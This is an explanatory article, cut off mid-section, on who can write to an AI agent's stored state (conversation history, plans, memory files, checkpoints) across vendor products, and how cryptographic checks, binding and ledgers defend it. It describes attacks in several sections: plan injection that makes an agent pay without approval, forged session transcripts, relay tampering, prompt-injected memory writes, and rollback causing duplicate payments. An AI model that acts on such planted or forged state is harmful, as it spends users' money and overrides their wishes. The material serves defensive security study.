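# Who can write to an AI agent's state and why it matters

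## Agent state and the ways of writing to it

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing a piece of software or booking a trip. The model writes out the next step, and ordinary software around it carries out that step (searching a website, editing a file, making a payment) and returns the result. Agent state is everything this software stores between calls to the model and feeds back to it later: the conversation so far, the plan, working notes, long-term memory and saved progress. The model chooses each action based on this text, so a person who can change the text can often change the action.

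Storage is necessary because a model retains nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that by default developers must send the full conversation with every request. The client, which is the software that calls the model, sends this conversation from the user's device or from a server that an application developer runs. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers. The client then sends only the new message and an identifier, and the vendor's software retrieves the rest. Even then, the model has to process the whole conversation on every call, and OpenAI bills the earlier messages as input each time.

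### One turn of a travel-booking agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI. The client assembles a list of items and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the client to run a function. After a tool call, the client runs the function, adds the call and its output to the list, and sends the list back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message.

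Take an imaginary agent that books travel. A user asks it for a flight. The client finds a note about this user from an earlier trip and puts it in the list along with the request. On the first call the model writes a plan. On the second it asks for a flight search, which the client runs. The list now looks like this:

| Item | Stored text |
|---|---|
| Memory note | The user prefers aisle seats. |
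| User request | Book a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 May, under €300. |
| Plan | (a) Search for flights. (b) Choose the cheapest refundable fare. (c) Show it to the user and wait for a yes. (d) Pay. |
| Tool call | Flight search: Lisbon to Oslo, 12 May |
| Tool result | Flight A, €180, no refund. Flight B, €210, refundable. |

On the third call, the model reads all five items. Steps (a) and (b) are settled, so it follows step (c) by showing the user Flight B and stopping.

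Suppose that before the third call somebody changes line (c) to "Reserve it with the saved card." The request, the search result and the model are unchanged. A model that follows its plan will next call the payment tool, and the user will learn about the €210 afterwards.

In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) divide an agent's context at a given step into the user's prompt (p), external data such as web pages (d), fixed knowledge (k) and the history (h). For an agent that plans, they add the plan (P). The model maps this context to a probability for each possible action, and the agent takes the most probable one. The action and its results then go into the next context. An edit to P alone, which they call plan injection, therefore changes the input to the decision, and its effects carry into later steps through h.

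The table lists most of the kinds of state that matter here. The history is the record of messages, tool calls and tool results that goes to the model on each call. The plan is the list of steps the agent has written for itself and consults as it works. A memory store consists of files or database records that carry information from one session to the next; the aisle-seat note came from one. The table leaves out scratchpads, which hold working notes or reasoning that the model produces for its own later use, and saved task progress, often called a checkpoint, which lets the software resume a half-finished job.

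In practice, the kinds of agent state overlap. Codex updates its plan through a tool, so the plan reaches the model as an entry in the history. A long history can approach the limit of the context window, which is the most text a model can handle in one call. Bolin explains that Codex then replaces the history with a shorter list that represents the conversation. This is called compaction. Usually a model writes the summary, which then becomes the agent's record of what happened.

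### Location, access and effect

Discussions of agent security often conflate three questions that need separate answers: where the agent's state is stored, who can write to it, and whether the model will act on what they wrote.

An agent's state can be stored on the client, on the vendor's servers, or in a third-party store, meaning a database or memory service that neither the client's operator nor the model vendor runs. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that put AI chatbots on public websites. Some kept the conversation on a server belonging to the website or the plugin's maker, and some left it with the model vendor. Eight plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, had the visitor's browser send the conversation history with each new message and did not check whether it had been altered. A visitor could therefore forge any earlier message, including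 one marked as a system instruction from the site's developer.

The location of an agent's state doesn't always determine who can write to it. If an AI travel agent's history is stored on a vendor's server, the user can't edit old messages, but a web page that the agent reads may still lead it to save a false note on that server. Conversely, a file on the user's own laptop can carry a cryptographic tag that exposes any edit. Some write access is an intended feature. Anthropic's documentation says that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", so the caller may write the model's side of the past conversation.

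Evidence that someone can write text into an agent's state does not show whether the model will act on it, which has to be tested separately. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, by adding a forged record to a saved session file and resuming the session. Each agent loaded the forgery as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. The agents ignored records in the wrong format, so the software checked a record's format but not its origin. Write access to the session file is therefore enough to forge a user message. The paper does not report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which an agent does what the attacker wanted.

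*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice and resist text inserted into their earlier reasoning or answers. The insertions argued against the model's usual preference on trivial questions, such as indie games against blockbusters. When asked whether anything had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the kind, and never flagged untouched text. More pointed questions raised detection of altered reasoning to 95%. Noticing an insertion and resisting it were partly separate. When an earlier answer was fabricated, the model returned to its own preference without flagging the insertion in 28% of trials, and flagged the insertion but went along with it in 4%. These figures are not rates for payments or shell commands, but they do show that we can't assume a model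 will follow whatever its history contains or that it will notice a forgery.

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that some experiments on memory measure successful writing and later use separately. The second figure then counts only cases where the write succeeded, so it can overstate how often the whole attack works. If half of all attempts get a note into memory and the agent acts on half of those notes, the attack works a quarter of the time.

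### Direct and induced writes

A direct write is a change that someone makes to stored or transmitted state using their own access to it, such as editing line (c) in the travel agent's database. The writer may be the user, a developer, an administrator or an intruder. Patlan and colleagues list three routes that don't require breaking into the model vendor's systems: poorly protected storage on the client, third-party cloud services that hold the context, and compromised browser extensions.

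A direct write can also happen in transit. Many agents reach the model through a relay, a service that passes requests and responses between them, often because it is cheaper or gives one account access to several vendors. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the relay ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the vendor, so it holds everything in plain text for the length of each request. It can alter the history sent to the model or the answer sent back. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) examines the second case, in which the relay changes a correct response before the agent acts on it, and the agent has no way to check. The altered response then enters the history like any other.

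Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones and found that nine injected malicious code. They also observed that no model provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model.

An induced write is a change that the agent or its memory routine makes because of text that someone else put in front of it. That person needs no access to the store. For example, a stranger could choose what the travel agent saves by planting a sentence on a hotel page that leads the agent to note that the user likes that hotel. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) assumes this kind of attacker, who has no privileged access and doesn't know which model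 is in use or what the memory contains. The attacker's first objective is to make the agent write to memory during normal work.

The distinction determines which defences can help. A cryptographic check can expose an edit by someone without the key. But when the agent saves the hotel note, its own software writes it with the right key and permissions, so every check passes. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes the failure as untrusted observation becoming trusted state, and adds that "filtering the current prompt cannot undo a write that already landed."

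### Terms for protecting stored text

Suppose the travel company stores the plan on the user's phone and wants to check whether anyone has changed it when it comes back. The company's server can attach a message authentication code, or MAC. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry defines this as a checksum that uses a secret key to detect both accidental and intentional changes. The server computes a short tag from the plan and the key, then sends the plan and tag to the phone. When they return, it computes the tag again from the returned plan. If line (c) has changed, the tags differ and the server rejects the plan. HMAC is a common type of MAC, and signed cookies on the web work in much the same way. The key has to stay on the server because anyone who has it can make a valid tag for their own plan.

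A MAC doesn't hide the data it protects. If the saved booking includes a passport number, the server can use authenticated encryption, so that the phone stores data it can't read and decryption fails if any byte is changed.

Neither technique prevents replay, in which someone presents a genuine, unaltered piece of state again at another time or in another place. A week later, for example, someone could present the user's "yes" to the €210 fare, which the server tagged, as approval for a second charge.

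Rollback means replacing the current state with an older genuine version. Suppose the travel agent pays for Flight B, then the software crashes and restores a checkpoint from just before the payment. Every tag on the checkpoint is valid, but the checkpoint shows that the agent has yet to pay, so it pays again. *ACRFence* (2026) reports this experiment with Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. The bank screened for duplicates by reference number, but the agent used a new number after the restore. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes the same gap in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, where an attacker who controls a remote receipt service can exploit the time between the payment and the checkpoint that would have recorded it.

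A system has to check that an agent's state is both current and unaltered. *ElephantAgent* (2026) handles the two separately. A ledger outside the agent records a fingerprint of each authorised state, and before the agent plans or acts, a checker compares the local copy with the latest entry. The checker sends a new random number with each query so that an old answer from the ledger can't be replayed.

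Binding ties protected state to one user, request or session, so that the software refuses it anywhere else. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) does this for payment mandates, the signed authorisations that let an agent spend money. The issuer hashes together the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted scope, and includes the hash in what it signs. The verifier recomputes the hash from the request it receives, so an approval for an airline fails at a hotel even though the signature is valid. Binding to a merchant would not by itself stop the airline from charging twice for the same task. The system also needs some record of order or use to prevent that. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) combines the two by binding each agent's context to a named user or agent and adding sequence numbers that expose old state.

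### Why state has force

Part of stored text's influence comes from its label. Each item in the initial prompt that Codex sends has a role, and Bolin lists the roles in descending order of weight: system, developer, user, assistant. A sentence on a web page arrives as a tool result, which vendors train models to treat with some caution. The same sentence looks like the agent's own earlier decision if it is in the plan, or like the user's wish if it is in a memory note that begins "The user prefers". Writing a claim to memory can also make it sound more certain. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which stored notes sometimes stated a claim more firmly than the user had, and toning the notes down made the agents rely on the claim less.

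The agent also acts with the full authority of the user whose machine it runs on. Li and colleagues stress that this applies to everything the model outputs, whether it stems from the user's request or from a tool result. Approval prompts and sandboxes limit that authority at the agent's boundary, but inside the agent, doubtful text has no lower level of privilege. Whoever edited the line in the travel plan did not need a card number, because the agent already had access to the card.

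Finally, state can outlast the session. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) notes that an injection typically ends with the session if the agent has no persistent memory, but persists if the agent saves the injected text and retrieves it later. The paper gives a simple model of how this risk accumulates. If each exposure has probability p of leaving a poisoned note, the chance of at least one after N exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 63% when p is 1% and N is 100. The formula assumes that exposures are independent and that nobody detects or deletes the notes, so it does not estimate the risk for a real product.

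In the tests by Li and colleagues, a note in a memory file reappeared in the next session under all three coding agents, and a note in the user-level file reappeared in every project. Deleting the file did not remove the text, because the session transcript already held a copy.

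## What vendor documents show about state kept by the client

In the simplest design, the client keeps the conversation and resends it on every call. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* presents this manual mode as the option for developers who need to manage or trim the context themselves, so editing the history is a normal use of the interface.

Even when the client keeps the state, OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default. A developer can turn this off, and OpenAI does so automatically for organisations with a zero data retention agreement. In manual mode the saved copy does not affect the next call, because the model reads the version that the client sends. The client can read and edit everything in that version except the model's reasoning, which OpenAI returns in encrypted form.

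Anthropic tells developers to return the model's output unchanged, and during tool use they must send back its thinking and tool-call blocks exactly as they received them. Developers can still write the ordinary text of the model's earlier answers themselves, including answers the model never gave. On Claude 4.5 and earlier models, they can also end the message list with the opening words of the model's next answer, and the model continues from there. Newer models return an error if the list ends this way.

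On most current Claude models, the caller can also insert a system message partway through the conversation, with the same authority as the system prompt. So whoever controls the message list can write the user's earlier requests, the model's earlier replies and the developer's rules.

Who controls the list depends on where the client runs. A coding agent on a laptop assembles the list there, so the laptop's owner controls it. On a developer's server, the developer's code assembles the list, and end users supply only what that code accepts. A website visitor can rewrite earlier turns if the server accepts the whole conversation from the browser, as with the eight website plugins that Kaya and colleagues identified. The server can prevent this by keeping the conversation in its own database and taking only the newest message from the browser.

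According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, organisations with a zero data retention arrangement can't call the company's API directly from a browser and have to send requests from their own back end. This rule doesn't stop the back end from forwarding a conversation history fabricated in the browser.

### How the memory tool divides the work

A developer who wants an agent to remember things between conversations can use the design in Anthropic's *Memory tool*. The model asks for file operations, and the developer's application carries them out on storage that the developer controls. Anthropic's example is a user who wants help with a customer service ticket:

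1. The application sends the request with the memory tool switched on. Anthropic's interface adds an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to look at its memory directory before doing anything else, and to record its progress because its context might be reset at any moment.
2. The model asks to view the directory `/memories`.
3. The application returns a listing, which includes a file of customer service guidelines and one of refund policies.
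4. The model asks for the guidelines, and the application returns the text.
5. The model uses the guidelines to help with the ticket.

The model saves notes in the same way, by sending the application requests to create a file, insert or replace text, or rename or delete something. It never accesses the storage directly. The application might map the `/memories` prefix to a separate folder for each user or to keys in a database. The model receives whatever text the application returns, so the developer can filter, correct or invent notes.

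The developer is also responsible for safety. The application has to check that each path stays inside the memory directory, or a request could reach files outside it, perhaps including another customer's notes. Some of Anthropic's sample programs leave out this check, but the company warns that a production system needs it. It also advises developers to limit file sizes, delete files that nobody has opened for a long time, and strip out sensitive data, which Claude "usually" refuses to save.

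None of these safeguards detects whether somebody has changed a note since the agent wrote it. A developer could add such a check, for example by storing a message authentication code with each note, because every read and write passes through the developer's code. The check would matter most where the notes record task progress. For long software projects, Anthropic suggests that each session update a progress log and that the next one start by reading it. If someone marks an unfinished feature as complete in that log, the next session may well skip it.

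### Files on the user's machine

Coding agents and personal assistants often store their state as ordinary files. The table covers Claude Code, Codex, Docker's agent software and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users run on their own machines. JSONL is a text format with one record per line, Markdown is plain text with simple formatting marks, and SQLite stores a database in a single file. The symbol `~` means the user's home folder.

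| State | Default location and format | What loads automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcripts | `~/.claude/projects/`, one JSONL file per session | The conversation, when the user resumes the session |
| Claude Code instructions | `CLAUDE.md` in a system folder, `~/.claude/`, the working folder and the folders above it | All of these, at the start of every session |
| Claude Code memory | `~/.claude/projects/`, in a `memory` folder for each project, as Markdown | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, `MEMORY.md` |
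| Codex transcripts | `~/.codex/sessions/`, JSONL | The conversation, when the user resumes the session |
| Codex instructions | `AGENTS.md` in `~/.codex/` and in folders from the project root down to the working folder | Up to 32 KiB in total, at the start of every run |
| Codex memory | `~/.codex/memories/`, Markdown | Existing memories, if the user has turned the feature on |
| OpenClaw memory | `~/.openclaw/workspace/`, Markdown | `USER.md` and `MEMORY.md`; after a reset, also the notes for today and yesterday |
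| Docker agent memory | `~/.cagent/memory/`, one SQLite database per configuration | The agent looks up entries by calling a tool |

According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, Claude Code restores the messages, tool calls and results from a transcript, along with the model in use, any unfinished goal and scheduled tasks that haven't expired. If Claude Code had compacted the conversation, the session continues from the summary and doesn't reload the original messages. If the summary contained a false statement, the model would then read it without those messages.

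Resuming from a terminal can also restore the permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking. The exception in Claude Code is the mode that skips all permission checks, which the user has to enable again at launch. A forged transcript therefore shouldn't be able to turn that mode on, though it could still give the agent a false record of what the user asked for. A user can also resume a transcript from anywhere on the disk by giving its full path, which makes sessions easy to move but also allows a file from somebody else to be loaded as the agent's history.

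These files are plain text, and Anthropic states that the operating system's file permissions are their only protection. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default but keeps memory files until the user or the agent removes them. Claude Code also provides a temporary scratchpad folder for drafts and intermediate results, where the agent can create and edit files without a permission prompt.

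Codex transcripts are similar. MemNexus' *OpenAI Codex Memory* (2026) gives their location and notes that users can resume them by ID. *Codex (OpenAI) Session Files Structure* describes them as event logs containing the user's messages, the model's text, tool calls and tool results.

**Instruction files.** A project's `CLAUDE.md` might explain how to build the software and which tests to run. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code joins all the instruction files it finds, putting those closest to the working folder last, and delivers them as a user message after the system prompt. After compaction, it rereads the project's main file from disk, so a change to that file can reach the model during the same session.

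Anthropic stresses that these instructions are context and that the model might not follow them. An organisation that wants to block a command has to use the client's permission settings, which apply whatever the model does. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, in which later files override earlier ones because they appear later in the prompt.

**Memory files.** Claude Code's automatic memory is on by default. The agent decides what to save, such as the user's preferences and corrections, deadlines, and where to find outside information. An index of these notes loads at the start of each session, and the agent opens longer notes when it needs them. Claude Code also records when the agent last wrote each note, to show how current it is. This date is stored as text in the same file, so anyone who can change the note can also change the date.

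Codex's memory is off by default. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that when memory is on, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for some time, then extracts useful points in the background and removes secrets from them. OpenAI treats the resulting files as generated state and advises users not to rely on editing them by hand. An experimental extension, *Chronicle*, builds more memories from images of the user's screen. OpenAI warns that this increases the risk of prompt injection from web pages on the screen.

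OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says there is "no hidden state": the model remembers only what the software saves to disk. OpenClaw keeps stable preferences, long-term facts and daily notes in separate files. Docker's *Memory Tool* describes a database instead, with tools for adding, searching, updating and deleting entries. All agents in the same configuration share the database unless the developer gives them separate paths, so the other agents can read a false entry written by one of them. The default path usually comes from the name of the configuration file, which suggests that two unrelated projects could share a memory if their configuration files have the same name.

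### Who can write to client-held state

The documents don't provide a single list of writers, but the storage locations largely determine it:

| Where the state is | Who can change it directly | How the agent adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| History on a developer's server | The developer and anyone with write access to the database; end users if the server accepts history from them | Replies and tool results enter the history |
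| History in a web page | The visitor, the site's own scripts, and browser extensions with access to the page | Replies and tool results enter the history |
| Memory tool storage | The developer and anyone with write access to the storage | Through operations that the application carries out |
| Transcripts on a user's device | The user, programs under the same account, and administrators | The client records messages and tool results |
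| Instruction files in a shared project | All of those, plus collaborators who can change the repository | By editing the files, for example when the user asks |
| Memory files and local databases | The user, programs under the same account, and administrators | As a routine part of its work |

If a user can write to files on a device, then in practice so can every program that runs with the user's permissions. OpenAI warns Chronicle users that other programs on the computer can access their memory files. A game or a downloaded script may have the same access as the text editor the user corrects notes in. Browser extensions with permission to change a web page can interfere with a conversation held there, but they don't normally have access to the folders where Claude Code and Codex keep their files.

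Collaborators can get text into the agent's context without access to the user's computer. If a colleague adds a line to `CLAUDE.md` in a shared repository and the user downloads the change, the line loads at the start of the next session, and the model receives it as part of a user message. When a project's file imports another file from outside the working folder, Claude Code lists the import and asks for approval the first time. Anthropic says this protects users from files that other people commit. The dialog covers those outside imports, but the colleague's line is in the project's own file.

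A synced folder adds writers in much the same way. Claude Code's memory normally stays on one machine, but the user can move it to any folder, and Docker's database path is configurable too. If the new location syncs with a cloud service, the user's other devices, a person who shares the folder or an intruder in the cloud account can change what the agent remembers. In Claude Code, a project's settings file can also set the location once the user has trusted the project folder, so collaborators can influence where the notes are stored.

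The agent is the hardest writer to exclude because it needs to be able to save notes. OpenAI offers a setting that stops Codex from creating memories from conversations that used web search or other outside tools. This blocks an obvious route for induced writes, but also prevents Codex from saving useful memories from those conversations.

### The case for holding the state, and its cost

Privacy is one of the strongest reasons to keep state on the client. Under Anthropic's original zero data retention arrangement, the company does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer. The memory tool qualifies because the customer controls how long the data lasts. Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent, generally doesn't qualify because it keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. A hospital or law firm that wants an agent with long-term memory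 may therefore have to store that memory itself.

This argument has become weaker for the most capable models. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards, on every platform that offers them. Eligible organisations can use a newer arrangement that keeps the retained safety data in their own storage. Even with zero retention, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Client-held state gives the customer control over the copy that the agent uses, but not always over other copies. For example, Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives organisations records of their members' activity, can hold transcripts of local Claude Code sessions for six years by default, though it leaves out sessions under zero retention.

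Another advantage is that customers can move their data. An application can start a conversation with another company's model and continue it with Anthropic's. A version of Claude Desktop for organisations that choose their own model provider keeps conversations and memory on the user's device. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can transfer them to a new computer by copying the folders or, if their organisation allows it, by exporting a zip file.

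Files are also easy to inspect and correct. If Claude Code has saved a false note about a project, including one that an attacker induced it to save, the user can open the memory folder and delete the note. This helps only if the user looks. The transcripts are less suited to inspection than the notes, since Anthropic describes their format as internal and liable to change between versions.

The drawback is that the vendor can't tell a genuine history from an edited one. Suppose the travel agent's client sends a conversation in which the user approves a €210 fare. The request looks the same whether the user wrote that approval or someone else inserted it. With zero retention, the vendor has no earlier copy to check against. Even a vendor with a copy couldn't treat every difference as tampering, because developers may trim the conversation or write the model's side of it. The interface would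 first need a way to mark which messages must remain as the model or user wrote them.

The Claude Desktop version that keeps data on the device writes an audit log for some sessions, and each entry can include a keyed hash linked to the entries before it. But the app never checks the hashes, and they don't show whether someone has removed entries from the end. The key is in a file beside the log, so a program that can read the key and edit the log could write false entries with valid hashes.

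Export files raise the same problem, because Claude Desktop can't verify who made them. It asks the user to confirm that the file is their own, and the agent then uses the imported memory right away, including in scheduled tasks. By contrast, the user must separately accept imported project instructions, and imported plugins, skills and scheduled tasks stay off until the user turns them on. An attacker who persuades a user to import a malicious file could therefore plant a memory more easily than a new scheduled task.

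In their security policy, OpenClaw's developers treat memory files as trusted state belonging to the person who runs the agent. They argue that anyone who can edit those files has already crossed the relevant security boundary, so they reject vulnerability reports that depend on write access to the files. They advise people who don't trust each other to use separate operating system accounts or separate machines.

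This is a reasonable position when the attacker can already run programs as the user. Such an attacker could often change the agent's settings or steal the user's files directly, so a signature on the memory would add little. The position is much weaker when the attacker has narrower access. A colleague who shares a repository or a synced folder with the user may be able to edit a text file there but not run anything on the user's laptop. If the agent reads that file, the colleague's edits could influence actions the agent takes with the user's accounts.

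Claude Desktop encrypts some credentials with the operating system's secure storage but leaves conversations unencrypted. A program on the same computer might be able to edit what the agent reads but not obtain the credentials the agent uses, so even a local program may benefit from acting through the agent.

OpenClaw no longer treats every file in its workspace as trusted. If its provenance records mark a memory file as untrusted, the software leaves that file out of the automatically loaded context and logs a warning.

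## What vendor documents show about state kept by vendors and third parties

A vendor that stores the conversation on its own servers doesn't have to trust the client's copy. OpenAI offers two ways to do this. In the first, the client puts the identifier of an earlier response in a request field called `previous_response_id`. If the user answers "yes" to Flight B, the client sends only that word and the identifier.

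The identifier doesn't have to belong to the latest response, so a developer can branch a conversation, for example to try a different itinerary. Branching can also act as a rollback. If the client continues from a response before the payment, the model reads a genuine history with no payment in it.

The second way uses a conversation object, which has a lasting identifier and works across sessions and devices. It holds messages, tool calls and tool results. The client names the conversation in each request, and OpenAI adds the new message and the model's output to it.

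OpenAI keeps stored responses for up to 30 days unless they are attached to a conversation. It keeps conversations and their attached responses until someone deletes them. OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention for conversation objects. It also stores no responses for customers with zero data retention, so they have to send the history themselves.

### Who can change a stored conversation

The main credential is the developer's API key. According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a key holder can start a conversation with up to 20 items already in it. The items can include messages in the user, assistant, system or developer role, and tool calls with results. OpenAI describes assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model". A developer can therefore store an answer the model never gave or a file search that never happened.

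There are ordinary reasons to do this, such as moving a conversation from another service. But it means a message's presence on OpenAI's servers shows only that the message arrived through the account, not that the model wrote it.

OpenAI's *Items* lists calls for adding, listing, retrieving and deleting the items in a conversation, but none for editing one in place. This does little to prevent tampering, because someone with the key can delete a message, or build a new conversation with a different version of events and point the application to it. A developer whose server keeps its own copy of the messages can check for tampering by retrieving the stored ones and comparing them.

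End users don't normally have the key, so they can change only what the developer's server allows. The server must check that each conversation belongs to the person asking for it. If it accepts any conversation identifier that a browser sends, one customer could add messages to another's conversation.

Microsoft's cloud platform has a similar conversation store with a feature for this problem. According to Microsoft's *Create conversation items*, a request can include a header that identifies the end user and limits the stored data to that person. The caller needs permission to impersonate users to use this header. A server with that permission can presumably write on behalf of any of its users, so an intruder who took over the server could do the same.

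### Memory stores in Claude Managed Agents

In Claude Managed Agents, each session starts with an empty context, and developers can attach memory stores to carry information between sessions. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store as a collection of text documents that belongs to a workspace, a division of the customer's account. A developer can attach up to eight stores when a session begins. Each appears as a folder under `/mnt/memory/` in the agent's sandbox, and the agent reads and edits the documents with its ordinary file tools. The agent's changes are saved to the store, where other sessions that share the store can read them.

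Customers can also run the sandbox on their own machines, where a worker program downloads a copy of each store and keeps it in sync. This suggests that other software on the machine could change the copy and the worker would then sync the change back to Anthropic.

Stores attach in `read_write` mode by default. The alternative is `read_only`, in which the file system rejects any write. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so even if a web page convinced the agent to change a refund policy, the change would fail.

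Anthropic's *Using agent memory* (June 2026 version) warns about the default setting, which lets an agent write to its memory store. If the agent processes untrusted input such as user prompts, web pages or the output of outside tools, a prompt injection could cause it to write malicious text to the store, and later sessions would read that text "as trusted memory". Anthropic recommends `read_only` for any store that the agent doesn't need to change. For example, a shop might keep its refund policies in a read-only store and each customer's preferences in a separate writable one. A prompt injection could still alter the preferences, because the agent has to be able to update them.

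A developer can also read and edit notes directly, through the API or Anthropic's web console. Every change creates a version record that normally can't be altered, and for the agent's own writes, the record includes the session that made the change. A developer who finds a false preference can trace it to the session that wrote it and restore the old text by writing it back.

These records have limits as evidence. Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, although it always keeps the recent versions of a note that still exists. Anyone with the key can also redact an old version, which erases its text but preserves the record of who made the change and when. Anthropic intends redaction for removing leaked secrets and handling users' deletion requests, but an intruder with the key could use it to hide what a note used to contain.

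Anthropic's API also lets a developer make an edit conditional on a hash of the note's current text. If another session has changed the note in the meantime, the hashes differ and the edit fails. This prevents accidental overwriting but not tampering, because the hash uses no secret key and the check is optional.

### Memory in consumer assistants

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot store memories for ordinary users. The user needs only a signed-in account to change them.

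Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation, either on its own or when the user asks. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can open, edit or delete each topic in the settings. Ordinary chats share this memory with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, when Cowork runs in the cloud. A false note from a chat can therefore reach an agent carrying out a task.

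According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT draws on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Gemini's version, Personal Intelligence, can use past chats, instructions and data from Google services including Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Photos. Users can also add, edit or delete saved facts.

For work accounts, Microsoft keeps Copilot's memories in a hidden folder of the user's Exchange mailbox. These memories include facts the user asked Copilot to save, inferences from past chats, and standing instructions. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, Copilot also builds memories by summarising emails, chats and meeting transcripts.

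Connections to email may let strangers influence an agent's memory. Anyone who knows a person's address can send them a message without having access to their account, and a memory routine that summarises the inbox will read it. These companies' descriptions don't show how often a false claim in an email ends up as a memory.

Removing a false memory can take several steps. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so OpenAI tells users to delete both, along with any other source that contains the information. Anthropic also keeps memories after the user deletes the conversation they came from. Google tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app that holds the information, because either could supply it again. Microsoft lets Copilot users delete saved memories individually, but switching off saved memories doesn't delete the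 existing ones. Copilot's inferences are separate, and they disappear when users switch off personalisation based on chat history.

Users also can't always see everything the assistant remembers. Anthropic says its settings page lists everything Claude remembers. But OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that may leave things out, and the list of sources under an answer may also be incomplete. A user who finds nothing wrong in the summary therefore can't be sure that ChatGPT has no false memories.

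The owner of a Claude team account can't view or edit members' individual memories in the settings, but can delete everyone's by turning the memory feature off. Anthropic logs that action but not the edits members make to their own memories, so if someone uses a member's unlocked laptop to change a memory, the organisation's audit log won't show it.

### Changes the vendor makes

Vendors also rewrite stored state themselves as a normal part of the service.

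**Compaction.** OpenAI can compact a conversation once it passes a length the developer sets. The result includes an encrypted item that carries the important parts of the earlier conversation and can contain definitions of tools the developer added during it. The client can store this item and send it back, but the developer can't read it. If a web page plants a false claim that the user already approved a payment, and the claim survives compaction, a developer who inspects the history may not find it.

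In Anthropic's system, Claude writes a summary on the server, and the summary replaces the older turns. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the developer can request a summary and insert it into the history, or Anthropic's software can do both when the conversation reaches a set length. Developers can keep the latest turns word for word and write their own prompt for the summary. For example, they might tell the model to preserve every approval exactly, though it could still get one wrong.

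Oracle's cloud service does this with less involvement from the developer. The application keeps sending the same conversation identifier while the service replaces older history with a shorter version, according to *Using Short-Term Memory Compaction for Conversations*.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears old tool results or reasoning, without summarising them, before the prompt reaches the model. The model can therefore receive less of the history than the client sent. The developer chooses this behaviour, so it isn't tampering, but the client's record may not explain what the model did.

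**Background curation.** According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), when ChatGPT's memory feature launched in April 2024, it saved memories only during a conversation, usually because the user asked. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds memories from past chats. The 2026 version bases the whole memory system on this process.

Dreaming also updates memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. This fixes a problem with the old system, which could keep recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. But it also lets a memory change without any new statement from the user. If the user cancelled the trip and never told ChatGPT, the new note could be false even though nobody attacked the system.

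Anthropic has a similarly named feature for its managed agents, which is still a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a developer gives it one memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions. Claude then merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted notes with the latest value, and adds new observations.

Dreams write to a new store and never modify the original. The developer can inspect the new store before attaching it to any session, which is a useful safeguard against bad summaries if somebody reads it. But the process prefers the latest value, so if a web page recently led the agent to record a false delivery address, the process might keep that address and discard the older, correct one.

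Dreaming could also let text bypass a read-only restriction. An agent with a read-only store can't save what it finds on a malicious page, but the page's text still enters the session transcript. If the developer later includes that transcript in a dream, a false claim from the page could end up in the new store the dream produces.

When a developer attaches a memory store, Anthropic automatically adds a short description of it to the system prompt. This includes the store's name, location and access mode, the developer's description of its contents, and any instructions for that session, up to 4,096 characters. The notes themselves reach the model later, as results of file operations. Whoever writes the description can therefore put text in a more authoritative position than the agent can by writing a note.

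### Memory services, checkpoint databases and relays

Developers can store an agent's state with a company that doesn't supply the model. Supermemory, for example, can store files for Claude's memory tool. The developer's application passes Claude's file operations to Supermemory, which stores each file as one document. The document's identifier is an encoded form of the file's path, and a label marks the document as coming from Claude's memory tool.

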